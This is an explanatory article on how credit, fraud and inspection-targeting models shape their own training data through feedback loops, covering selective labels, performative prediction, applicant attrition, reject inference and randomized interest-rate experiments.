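# Feedback loops in credit, fraud and regulatory models

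## How a model's decisions return to it as data

A feedback loop occurs when a predictive model's decisions change the people, behaviour or data that its later predictions rest on. Banks use predictive models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and both banks and payment companies use them to estimate whether an account application or a payment is fraudulent. Tax offices, benefit agencies and inspectorates use targeting models, which rank people or firms for investigation or inspection. All of these models learn from records of past cases, and once a model is in use, its decisions help determine what later records contain.

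People who run or oversee these systems worry about two effects. A gap in treatment between two groups, such as in how often a bank wrongly refuses their members, can widen from one version of the model to the next without anyone changing the design. People who think a system treats them badly may also stop applying or cooperating, which removes them from the data. Neither effect is inevitable. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers, ran a simulation and concluded that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The result depends on how the parts of a particular system connect, so the first step is to diagram those connections.

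### One loan application

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank records her features, the facts it has when it makes the decision, such as her income, debts and credit score. A model uses these to make a prediction, say an 85% chance that she will repay. This is above the threshold in the bank's decision rule, say 80%, so the bank lends. Over the next two years she repays or defaults. The bank records this outcome as a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", for the model to learn from. Later the bank retrains the model by fitting it again on newer data, some of it shaped by the bank's past decisions. The retrained model then scores the next applicant.

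If the prediction had been 75%, the bank would not have made the loan, and it would have had no repayment or default to record. This problem is called selective labels. The institution sees outcomes for only some cases, and its own decisions determine which ones. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that hiring has the same structure, since an employer observes the job performance only of the people it hires.

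The chain runs from applicant to features, prediction, decision, outcome, label and training data. Feedback occurs when the decision affects another stage, but it forms a loop only if the system later uses what the decision changed. If a bank could obtain repayment records for everyone, including applicants it refused, its decisions would not select its training data, even if it retrained on those records every month. A high interest rate that pushes a borrower into default harms the borrower at once, but it forms a loop through the label only when that default enters the data for a later model.

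### Performative prediction

Machine learning normally assumes that the cases a model will meet come from a fixed population. Performative prediction drops this assumption. It is prediction that changes the outcomes or the population it is about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the formal definition in 2020, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy it described. The central quantity is the performative risk of a model:

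PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, such as the weight it puts on income. Each case z consists of an applicant's features and the outcome. The loss is a penalty that grows with the model's error on that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once the model with parameters θ is in use, and E is the expected value, here the average penalty over those cases. Ordinary machine learning uses the same formula with a fixed D. In the performative version, θ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and affects the population they are tested on.

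Suppose that people with a certain profile default in 10% of cases at a bank's standard interest rate and in 14% at a higher rate (the numbers are invented). A model trained on standard-rate loans puts their risk at 10%. The bank considers this high and charges these applicants more, which raises their default rate to 14%. The estimate was exactly right on the old data, but it is four percentage points too low for the population that the bank has now created, and performative risk counts this second error. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) discuss the same mechanism in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and suggest predicting default separately for each interest rate as a possible repair. Applicants may also change their payment patterns because they know that a model is scoring them, an effect the researchers consider harder to fix.

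The more expensive loan is a self-fulfilling prediction, in which acting on a forecast makes the forecast event more likely. Inspection often produces the opposite, a self-negating prediction. A targeting model ranks a factory as high-risk, the owner hears that inspectors are coming and repairs the fault, and the inspectors find nothing. The prediction led to the repair, but in the records it looks like a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how this can damage trust, using pandemic forecasts as its example. Measures taken because of a forecast hold the disease back, and the public then concludes that the forecast was wrong.

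Good accuracy figures also become harder to interpret. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into its loss on the current population and the change in loss when the population shifts in response. A model can reduce the first part by learning, which means fitting people as they are, and the second by steering, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict. For example, a lender's model becomes more accurate if the lender's prices make doubtful borrowers default more reliably, but that improvement comes from harming the borrowers.

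Retraining may not reveal that a model has influenced its own data. If the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model, repeated retraining settles on a performatively stable model, which is the best fit for the population it has produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. The data give no reason to doubt the model, although a different model might have done better on the population it would have produced.

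### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the system diagram a decision changes. Their five types covered every example they found in the literature on fairness in repeated decisions, and the types could be divided further.

In a sampling loop, a model's decisions change which people it later assesses. If a bank refuses most applicants from one district, their neighbours may stop applying. The bank's figures can then look better because the people it served worst are no longer counted among its applicants.

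An individual loop changes the person or firm itself. A refused loan can leave a small business without the machine it needed to earn more, so the business is less able to repay when it applies again. A feature loop changes only what the institution can measure. The standard example is the credit score, which rises when a borrower repays and falls when the borrower defaults.

In an outcome loop, the decision affects the event that the model predicts, as when a higher interest rate causes a default and the default becomes training data. In a model loop, the decision determines which cases enter the training data, as when a lender trains its model only on the loans it granted. If the lender also validates the model only on accepted applicants, the test leaves out the same rejected applicants as the training data and can't show how the model performs on them.

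Two of the five types of feedback loop have adversarial variants, in which people respond strategically, though not necessarily dishonestly, to get a better decision. In the individual variant, their behaviour actually changes. For example, where an inspectorate has too few staff to visit every site, violations can fall at the sites it visits and rise at the ones it never visits. In the feature variant, only the appearance changes. An applicant may open several credit lines to improve a credit record without becoming any better able to repay. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraudsters altering the patterns that a detection system has learned to catch. For a regulator, the distinction separates firms that comply from firms that only look compliant. Pagan and colleagues admit that the literature often blurs this distinction. They found no adversarial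 examples of the other three types.

Lending can contain all five loops at once, running at different speeds. A loan's price affects that loan's outcome, while a fall in applications shows up only in later rounds.

The model loop does not require anyone to react to the model's decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme example. Applied to lending, every applicant in it would repay. A single feature equals −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model multiplies this feature by a weight, which can range from zero to some maximum, and accepts everyone whose score is at least zero. With complete data the best weight is zero, and the lender accepts all applicants. If the lender instead starts with any weight above zero, it accepts only the +1 group and sees only their repayments, all of them good.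 A larger weight fits these cases better, so retraining drives the weight to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing 90% of its applicants, all of whom would repay, and its records contain no evidence against the policy. The example proves that the error can be as large as the range of models allows. Whether real lenders come anywhere near that error is an empirical question.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of loop for an online platform with a thousand users in two groups, which recommends an item to users if it predicts enough interest. The sampling loop did the most visible damage, shrinking the group with less initial interest from 504 users to 89, because users who got no recommendation left and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The individual loop drove the two groups' interests further apart. In the outcome loop, a model that began without bias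 came to overstate one group's interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and understate the other's by as much.

The feature loop had the opposite effect. The platform at first understated the second group's interest by 0.2, and the error disappeared as accurate new information came in. A lender gets such information mainly from the people it accepts, so its error about an undervalued group that it refuses is less likely to be corrected. With the model loop, predictions soon became accurate for the first group but took far longer for the second. The second group's predictions became accurate only because random noise in the features let a few of its members past the threshold. A lender can let such people through deliberately with a random approval sample, in which it accepts some applicants by lot, whatever their score, so that their outcomes represent everyone who applies.

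These are simulations of a recommender, with reactions that the researchers chose. They show that loops can push bias in either direction, so knowing that a loop exists is not enough to call it harmful. They don't show how often each direction occurs in credit or inspection.

### Which labels go missing

Selective labels take a different form in each field, and what the institution writes down when it knows nothing differs too.

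| Field | Decision that hides the outcome | What nobody learns | What the records then contain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The lender refuses the applicant | Whether the applicant would have repaid | Features but no outcome | Valdrighi and colleagues |
| Account fraud | The bank blocks the application | Whether the applicant was a fraudster | Often a "fraud" label | Pombal and colleagues |
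| Inspections and audits | The agency does not visit | Whether the firm broke the rules | Often "compliant", or a zero that looks like it | EPA; Bourazas and colleagues (both below) |

Lenders can at least see that repayment outcomes are missing for the applicants they refused. They can try to fill in those outcomes with reject inference, a family of methods that estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, but the results are still estimates rather than observed repayments.

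In account fraud, the gap is easy to overlook because an application can be labeled as fraud even though its true outcome is unknown. *Turning the Tables* (2022), which describes data from a large consumer bank, puts fraud at between 0.85% and 1.5% of account applications, depending on the month. The bank rejects applications flagged as fraud. Pombal and colleagues add that banks usually limit the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants that the model flags, to 5%. At that rate, if 1% of 10,000 applications were fraudulent, the model would flag 495 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Even if it also caught all 100 fraudsters, more than four in five flagged applicants would be honest. A bank that stored every flag as confirmed fraud would train its next model on fraud cases that were mostly honest applicants.

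Inspection records err in the other direction, by showing some violators as compliant. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes compliance information on about 800,000 facilities in its online ECHO database. In a version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* archived in 2016, EPA warns that many facilities, especially smaller ones, may not have had a recent inspection, and that those with undiscovered violations appear in the system as compliant. EPA also writes that it and the states use these data to help decide where to focus enforcement. This creates a feedback loop even without a machine-learning model. Tips, legal requirements and the facilities' own reports also guide inspections, which should weaken the loop.

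*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of Greek tax audits, treats a firm without detected fraud as unlabeled rather than compliant, because the authority may never have audited it or the audit may have missed something. The paper also shows that if the authority misses the same share of fraud everywhere, the records understate every firm's risk by the same factor and the ranking of firms stays correct. Uneven detection can make the ranking wrong, and a model that chooses which firms to audit makes detection uneven. Suppose 10% of firms break a rule in each of two regions, and inspectors visit half the firms in the first region and a tenth in the second. If every visit to an offender uncovers the violation, the records show 5% offenders in the first region and 1% in the second. A model that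 treated unvisited firms as compliant would rate the first region five times as risky and send still more inspectors there.

An inspector's visit does not guarantee an accurate label either. *Beyond Ads* (2021), on algorithms in law and public policy, warns that a model trained on inspectors' findings may direct resources to where inspectors are strictest. *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* (2026), which uses tax compliance in Togo as its example, argues that a model trained only on what the authority observes will underestimate non-compliance, because firms that break the rules have a reason to hide the evidence.

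Lenders and fraud teams miss different mistakes than inspectorates do. A bank eventually finds out about the bad borrowers and fraudsters it accepted, but not about the good customers it turned away. An inspectorate finds out which visits were wasted, but not which offenders it failed to visit. Each can use its ordinary records to correct one kind of error, while the other kind can accumulate unnoticed.

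### When a gap grows

How much accumulates depends on how strongly each round affects the next. The performative risk formula cannot express this, because D(θ) has no memory: as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the population in the basic setup reacts to each model as if it were the first. Amplification means growth of a gap between groups because of the loop, as distinct from a gap that merely persists. A simple model captures it:

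gap(t+1) = k × gap(t) + b

The gap might be the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of wrongful refusal. A round, t, is one cycle of decisions and retraining. The term b is what causes outside the loop add in every round, for instance thinner credit files for one group. The gain, k, is the share of a gap in one round that the loop carries into the next. With b at 2 points and no gap at the start, the model gives these values:

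| Gain k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | Nowhere; it keeps growing |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a deployed system. Once the gap settles, it equals k times itself plus b, so its final size is b / (1 − k). With b at 2 points, the final gap is 4 points if k is 0.5 and 20 points if k is 0.9. Small changes in k matter more when k is close to 1, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the final gap to 40 points. If k is 1 or more, the gap grows without limit.

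In round 2, shown in the second column of results, a system with a gain of 0.9 has a gap of 3.8 points. This is almost the same as the 4 points at which a system with a gain of 0.5 levels off, but the gap in the first system has barely begun to grow. Baumann (2025) observes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at a single point in time. An auditor using that method could not tell these two systems apart.

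A loop that corrects errors has a negative gain. With a gain of −0.5, the gap settles at about 1.3 points, below the 2 points that would persist with no loop. This is what "reduce" means in Pagan and colleagues' finding. Engineers call such a loop negative feedback and a reinforcing one positive feedback, but other writers use the same words for "harmful" and "beneficial", so giving the sign and size of k is safer. The equation is simpler than any real system. A difference in refusal rates cannot exceed 100 points, so a growing gap must eventually level off, possibly at a stable and very unequal state.

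### Questions to ask of any system

Four questions are enough to draw the loops of an unfamiliar system.

- Who enters? Compare the people who apply, or the firms on the inspection list, with everyone who could be there, and look for groups whose numbers have fallen since the model came into use. Approval rates alone will not reveal people who have given up.
- Whose outcome does the institution see? For each possible decision, find out what it learns afterwards and what it writes in the record when it learns nothing. Ask too whether any cases escape the model's selection, through a random approval sample in lending or, in enforcement, a random audit, an inspection or investigation whose target comes from a lottery and not from the model.
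- Who can react? Applicants, fraudsters and firms can, and so can inspectors who know a site's risk score before they arrive. Establish what each of them knows about the model, and whether they change their conduct or only the features it measures.
- What goes back in? Go through the fields of the next training set and the next validation set, and mark each one that an earlier decision could have touched: labels, credit scores, interest rates, fraud flags, inspection histories. Each mark is an arrow in the drawing.

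## Credit: who applies and whose repayment is seen

A lender has no repayment records for people who never applied, which matters for the sampling loop, or for people it refused, which matters for the model loop. The model loop is easier to measure because a lender can approve some applicants at random and see how those it would normally refuse repay their loans. It cannot do this for people who never apply.

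### How decisions change who applies

A lender's past decisions can affect who applies next through word of mouth. People who get a loan recommend the lender to relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who often have similar incomes and credit histories, and people who are refused may discourage those around them from applying. Marketing can have the same effect on a larger scale. Some advertising platforms let a company supply a list of its customers and then show adverts to people who resemble them, known as a look-alike audience. If the list contains only approved borrowers, the adverts will mostly reach the kind of people the model already approves.

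Economists call people who want credit but don't apply because they expect a refusal "discouraged borrowers". The lender has less data on them than on refused applicants, because it doesn't even have their features.

Interest rates also affect who borrows. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants. Eighty are safe borrowers with a 5% chance of default and 20 are risky ones with a 25% chance, so 9% default on average. The lender raises its interest rate, and half of the safe borrowers take a cheaper offer elsewhere. The risky borrowers have no cheaper offer and stay. The average default rate rises to 11.7%, although each borrower's risk is unchanged, and a lender that retrains its model on these loans has a reason to raise its rate again. Economists call this adverse selection, and Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss built a theory of credit rationing on it in 1981.

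Better data can attract some borrowers and put off others. Nguyen (2025), in *The Distributional Effects of Data Interoperability*, reconstructed the mortgage searches of nearly 750,000 US borrowers between 2018 and 2021. From 2019, some lenders belonged to a network through which a borrower's bank could send them financial records directly. These lenders gained applications and had fewer defaults than other lenders, at similar prices. Applying had become less work, and the records probably improved their screening. Nguyen then fitted an economic model to the data. It predicts that if every lender joined, the share of risky borrowers who never apply would nearly double because they would expect closer screening to expose them, though nobody has observed this effect.

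A change in the applicant pool can also make a good credit model look bad. *Screening with Price and Data* (Li and Shimer, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a lender with better data may find it profitable to serve a riskier pool. With settings based on the US online lender Upstart, the model gives a default rate of 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for traditional banks with poorer data. Defaults may therefore rise after a lender upgrades its model because of who applied and whom the lender chose to serve, even if the new model predicts better.

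### Discouraged borrowers in surveys

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys US consumers about credit every four months. Discouraged borrowers made up 5.5% of respondents in June 2024, 8.5% in February 2025 and 7.2% in June 2025, according to a news report on the survey (Derby, 2025). By October 2025 their share had risen to 8% and the rejection rate had reached 24.8%, the highest in the survey's history, according to EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025).

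Rejections then fell sharply. PYMNTS's *Credit Applications Hit 3-Year Peak as Banks Slash Rejection Rates* (2026) reports a rejection rate of 15.9% for February 2026, while the share of people who had applied for credit in the past year rose from 41.4% to 44.4%. In June 2026, the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) found that the rejection rate had changed little, at 16.1%, and that applications were at their highest since October 2021.

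A sampling loop would produce this pattern, but so would an improving economy that raised both demand and approvals. Most of the extra demand in February was for higher credit card limits, according to Cyprus Mail's *US credit applications hit four year high as families seek higher limits* (2026). Card applications grew most among people with good to very good credit scores, who had little reason to feel discouraged.

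These headline figures combine all respondents, so they can't show whether discouragement is more common in some ethnic, sex or age groups than in others. They also don't show how many discouraged borrowers a lender would have approved. Someone who correctly expects a refusal loses little by not applying, but someone who wrongly expects one misses out on a loan, and the lender's next model is built without a repayment record that might have improved its predictions for similar people.

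### When refusals spread through a social network

*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates a bank whose applicants see what happens to people they know. The researchers created 4,000 artificial applicants to train the bank's model and 1,000 to test it, split about evenly between two groups. Each applicant had ten fixed contacts, eight from their own group, and could apply in each of five rounds.

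After a refusal, an applicant stopped applying in any of three cases:

- The applicant could have repaid, and the bank had also refused them in the previous round.
- Among the applicant's contacts, the bank was refusing the applicant's own group more often than the other group. This rule lets one person's refusal drive another person away.
- The applicant would in fact have defaulted.

When the bank's model had no fairness rule, only 15% of applicants remained in the fifth round. If the two groups were the same size, about 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other remained in the second round, compared with about 8% and 22% in the fifth. Members of the disadvantaged group thus went from being about two-thirds as likely to remain as everyone else to little more than one-third as likely, even though the gap in retention narrowed from 26.6 to 14 percentage points.

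The bank's fairness figures were misleadingly good for a similar reason. Many of the people the bank treated worst had left, so the figures looked better than in a version of the simulation where nobody could leave. A rule requiring equal approval rates overcorrected, so the other group left faster. A rule based on how decisions would affect each group's later chances of approval kept retention almost equal between the groups, but only 24% of applicants remained.

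The researchers' rules produce departures on this scale, and no newcomers replace those who leave the simulation. It shows that departures can hide a gap, but it doesn't estimate how many real applicants leave.

### Groups that leave a system that serves them badly

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out an early mathematical theory of this process. For each group, they wrote:

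users(t+1) = users(t) × ν(error) + newcomers

Here ν (nu) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the model's error for their group rises. In each round, the model trains on the users who remain.

In one example, a model makes a single guess for everyone. The right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the error is the squared distance from the right answer. While the groups are equal in size, the guess with the lowest average error is 0, which is equally bad for both. If chance gives the +1 group 51% of the users, the best guess rises to 0.02. That group then gets a smaller error and the other a larger one, so more of the smaller group's members leave.

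The paper assumes that the share of users who stay is ν = e^(−error), so 37% stay when the error is 1. If each group also gets 1,000 newcomers a round, a lead of 63 users grows to 70 in the next round, a factor of about 1.1. Even the slightest imbalance therefore keeps growing until the model serves mainly one group. Another example started with two equal groups and a model that was about equally accurate for both, but after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group was left.

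The theory concerns services such as speech recognition, where people leave because the system makes mistakes. Borrowers may leave because of refusals or prices instead, which affects the choice of remedy. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that a fairness rule can keep each group's share of users stable if it equalises whatever makes people leave. Equalising something else can make the shares drift further apart.

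The evidence above from real lending covers only separate links of the loop. The New York Fed measures how many people hold back from applying, and Nguyen observed applications shifting between lenders after a change in how some of them obtained data. Neither traces one lender's refusals to fewer applications from the same group and then to a worse model for that group. The evidence for the complete loop, in which the gap widens, comes from theory and simulation.

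### Learning only from the loans a lender granted

Refusals can leave a lender with no repayment record for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to Lending Club, a US online lender. Lending Club granted 53,367 of them and refused the other 337,277, so 86% have no repayment record.

Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, found out more about such people by approving 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these with 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted in the usual way and 18,047 that it had refused. The paper counts a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the loans accepted in the usual way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

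The refused applicants must have been much riskier on average, but the counts aren't enough to calculate exactly how risky they were. If the two files matched the proportions in which people applied, Monedo would have accepted 69% of applicants, and the overall bad rate could not have exceeded 58% even if every refused applicant had failed to repay. The files therefore probably don't match those proportions. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If that is right and all the samples describe the same population, between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have failed to repay.

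### Why testing on accepted loans flatters a model

Lenders usually train and test a new model on loans that an earlier model approved. Suppose the old model accepted 300 people and the new one would also accept 300, but only 200 people are in both groups. Of these 200, ten are bad borrowers. The old model refused the other 100 people the new model would accept, and 60 of them would be bad borrowers. A test on past loans covers only the 200 and gives a bad rate of 5%, while the true rate for the new model is 70 out of 300, or 23%.

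Kozodoi and colleagues simulated this over 500 rounds, with artificial applicants and a lender that retrained its model on every loan it had granted so far. The bad rate among people the model would approve was about 1.4% when measured on accepted loans, but about 21% when measured on new applicants who represented the whole population.

The error was much smaller in Monedo's real data, where tests on accepted loans misjudged the same bad rate by about 3.6 percentage points (the true rate was roughly 24%). That is still enough to disrupt a lender's budget, but the simulation should not be taken as typical.

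Such tests can also pick the wrong model. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained models with different settings and ranked them twice, once by their performance on accepted loans and once on an unbiased sample that included applicants who would normally be refused. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.0132, so performance on accepted loans was almost no help in choosing the model that did best on the unbiased sample.

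Repeated retraining makes the problem harder to notice. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) took three real loan datasets from Taiwan, China and the United States and hid the outcome of everyone their simulated bank refused. They then compared the bank's model with one given all the outcomes. Over successive rounds, the bank's model lost a little accuracy in most cases, but its recall (the share of good payers it accepts) rose.

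The rise in recall came from the way the data accumulated. Suppose a bank's first dataset contains 1,000 good payers, of whom the model would accept 900, for a recall of 90%. The bank later adds 1,000 good payers it accepted, but those it refused never enter the data. Measured recall therefore rises to 95% even if the bank keeps turning people away at the same rate. Everyone in the three datasets had already obtained credit, so the experiment leaves out the people the original lenders refused. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) concludes that under repeated retraining, strategies that make selection bias worse can score better on standard performance measures.

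### How reject inference works

A lender using reject inference usually adds refused applicants, with estimated outcomes, to the accepted loans and trains a new model on both. The methods differ mainly in how they assign those outcomes.

The crudest method labels every refused applicant as bad. It needs no model, but it assumes that the lender almost never refuses a good payer. In cutoff labelling, the lender trains a model on accepted loans, scores the refused applicants with it, and labels those above a chosen risk, say 50%, as bad and the rest as good. This assumes that the model works for people unlike those it was trained on, and any mistakes it makes are treated as correct labels in the new training data.

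Parcelling accounts for the possibility that refused applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. The lender sorts them into score bands and assigns each band a bad rate. If 30% of accepted borrowers in a band went bad, it might assume 36% for the refused. It then picks 36 of every 100 refused applicants in the band at random and labels them bad. The method works if the lender guesses the extra risk correctly, but it has no repayment data on refused applicants to check its guess.

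The lender may also have refused people for reasons missing from its data. Suppose a loan officer turns down applicants who have a court judgment against them, and the model has no field for court judgments. Refused applicants will then be riskier than accepted ones with identical features. Statisticians call the refused applicants' unobserved repayment outcomes "missing not at random".

The Heckman model, published in 1979, addresses this case. It estimates one equation for approval and another for default, then checks whether the parts that the features don't explain are correlated. If applicants who were approved despite features that made approval unlikely also default less often than those features predict, the lender probably used information about risk that the features don't capture, and the model adjusts its predictions. The standard version assumes that the unexplained parts follow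 a normal distribution. It also works badly when approval and default are very closely related, as they are for a lender with an accurate model.

Bias-aware self-learning, the method that Kozodoi and colleagues developed, labels only some of the refused applicants:

1. Remove the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information.
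2. Train a simple model on the accepted loans and use it to score a random selection of the remaining refused applicants.
3. Label only those with the highest and lowest predicted risk, and label more of them bad than good, since refused applicants are riskier on the whole.
4. Add them to the training data, train a more powerful model on the result and estimate how well it would do on all applicants.
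5. Repeat until the estimate stops improving.

This assumes that the simple model's most confident predictions about people are correct. It is not meant to remove all the bias, because wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones.

### What reject inference gains, and what better testing gains

Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model with each method and tested it on Monedo's random approval sample. The table's last column gives the bad rate among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. Reweighting, also in the table, gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the wider applicant population, without adding labels.

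| Training method | What it relies on | Bad rate among accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | Accepted loans represent applicants well enough | 23.9% |
| Label all refusals bad | Almost no refused applicant would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Cutoff labelling | The first model also works for refused applicants | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | The lender guesses their extra risk correctly | 24.0% |
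| Heckman model (two-step version) | Hidden reasons for refusal take the form the model expects | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | The recorded features explain the refusals | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | The first model's most confident predictions are right | 22.1% |

The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, so several of these methods are hard to tell apart from doing nothing. Labelling all refused applicants bad made the results much worse, as expected if a sixth or more of them would have repaid. Bias-aware self-learning prevented about 18 bad loans per 1,000 accepted, but this result comes from one lender, Monedo, where three of the researchers worked at the time. In their simulations, the method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by learning only from accepted loans. The Heckman model did better when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the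 model's decisions, but Monedo's approvals were fully automated.

A lender can rarely tell from its own data which assumption holds. One family of corrections for hidden reasons requires a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts repayment but played no part in approval once the other features and repayment are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one among 13 features in 9,780 applications to a German bank. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote had used months at the current address because it had almost no influence on approval, but it turned out to have almost no connection with repayment either. None of the other features qualified, and neither did any of six features in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club in 2014.

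A competent lender can be expected to use features that predict repayment when deciding whom to approve. Lending Club also had a minimum credit score, and 66% of the applicants it declined in 2014 were below the lowest score it funded. Because there are no loans in that range, any estimate of whether these applicants would have repaid is extrapolated from borrowers with higher scores. Bücker also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that reject inference during repeated retraining can raise accuracy while recall collapses.

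Judging by Monedo's data, lenders have more to gain from testing their models properly. Kozodoi and colleagues propose Bayesian evaluation, which adds refused applicants to the test data. The method repeatedly assigns each of them a provisional outcome at random, using the probability from an existing risk score, so someone with a 70% risk counts as bad in about 70% of the draws. The lender then averages the model's performance across the draws.

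On the Monedo data, the method reduced the error in the estimated bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. It requires existing scores that carry some information about refused applicants, and test data that contains accepted and refused people in realistic proportions. In the simulations, it outperformed testing on accepted loans even when the researchers made the scores much worse.

The researchers also estimated the added profit per loan, assuming an average loan of $375 and a lender that loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. Bias-aware self-learning added $2.97, and Bayesian evaluation added $29.27 by helping the lender choose what share of applicants to accept. The second figure looks too high, because the paper elsewhere puts the gain from better evaluation at 5.67 cents per dollar lent at most, or about $21 on a $375 loan. Even $21 is about seven times the gain from bias-aware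 self-learning. A lender that can't change its acceptance rate would benefit less from better evaluation.

### Lost accuracy and unequal treatment

None of these results shows that the model loop treats one group worse than another. Kozodoi and colleagues measured accuracy and profit for all applicants together. If missing outcomes raise the rate of wrongful refusals from 10% to 15% in each of two groups, the model is worse but there is still no gap between them. If the rate instead rises to 12% in one group and 20% in the other, an eight-point gap opens that an overall accuracy figure would not reveal.

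The effects may be uneven across groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically served poorly, mainly because their credit files contain less information. Refusing more applicants from these groups would keep their files thin. In a theoretical model of hiring, Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, assume that a firm judges applicants more accurately if it has recently hired from their group. Two equally skilled groups can then end up with very different hiring rates. Hiring from a group settles at a steady rate if the firm's initial judgement of that group is precise enough, but eventually drops to zero if the precision starts below a threshold. The same could happen in lending if a lender's accuracy depends as strongly on recent loans to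 a group, but the model does not test whether it does.

Reject inference could narrow such a gap or widen it. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people from one group and 300 from another, and labels them all bad. If a quarter of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the lender has added 25 false defaults to the first group's records and 75 to the second's. *Reject Inference* (2025), a study that uses Lending Club data, warns in its abstract of this kind of amplification and notes that researchers have paid little attention to how these methods affect fairness.

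## Credit: when a refusal or a higher price changes the borrower

A lender's decisions can change borrowers as well as the records about them. A lender can charge a higher interest rate to a borrower it predicts is likely to default, which makes default more likely and so seems to confirm the prediction. A refusal can have a similar effect if the applicant then has to borrow from a more expensive lender.

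The strength of this loop is hard to measure. Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but lenders charge those rates to people who already looked risky, and high rates also drive safer applicants away. To separate the effect of the rate from these other causes, researchers need borrowers who made the same decision to borrow and then paid different rates by chance.

### Experiments with interest rates

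In *Observing Unobservables* (2008), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. In 2003 the lender mailed loan offers at randomly chosen rates to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records, and 4,348 of them borrowed. In 41% of cases, the client agreed to the advertised rate and then learned the actual rate would be lower. Differences in repayment between clients who accepted the same offer but paid different rates came from the rate itself, while differences between clients who accepted different offers but paid the same rate came from selection.

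The interest rate itself had little effect on repayment. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the share of months in which borrowers were behind from about 22% to 21.4%, and this result was only marginally significant. Selection had no clear effect either. A promise about future loans had a larger effect. The lender told some borrowers that they would keep their low rate for a year if they repaid on time, and they defaulted 13% to 21% less than average. Expecting cheaper credit later gives people a reason to repay, and a lender may remove that reason if its model keeps classing them as high-risk whatever they do.

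A larger experiment in Mexico changed the rates of people who already had a credit card, so the new rates could not affect who signed up. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) reports that a bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months. About 19% of cardholders defaulted. Charging 15% instead of 45% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, less than the 8.6 points that regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted. The lower rate made no difference to default among the newest customers, who defaulted twice as often as those who had held the card for at least two years.

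Losing a job raised default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates over the same period. The researchers estimate that job loss has a larger effect because it takes more money from a borrower's budget, and that each peso lost affects default about equally in both cases. If so, the feedback loop between higher interest rates and default should be stronger for loans whose interest takes a larger share of the borrower's income.

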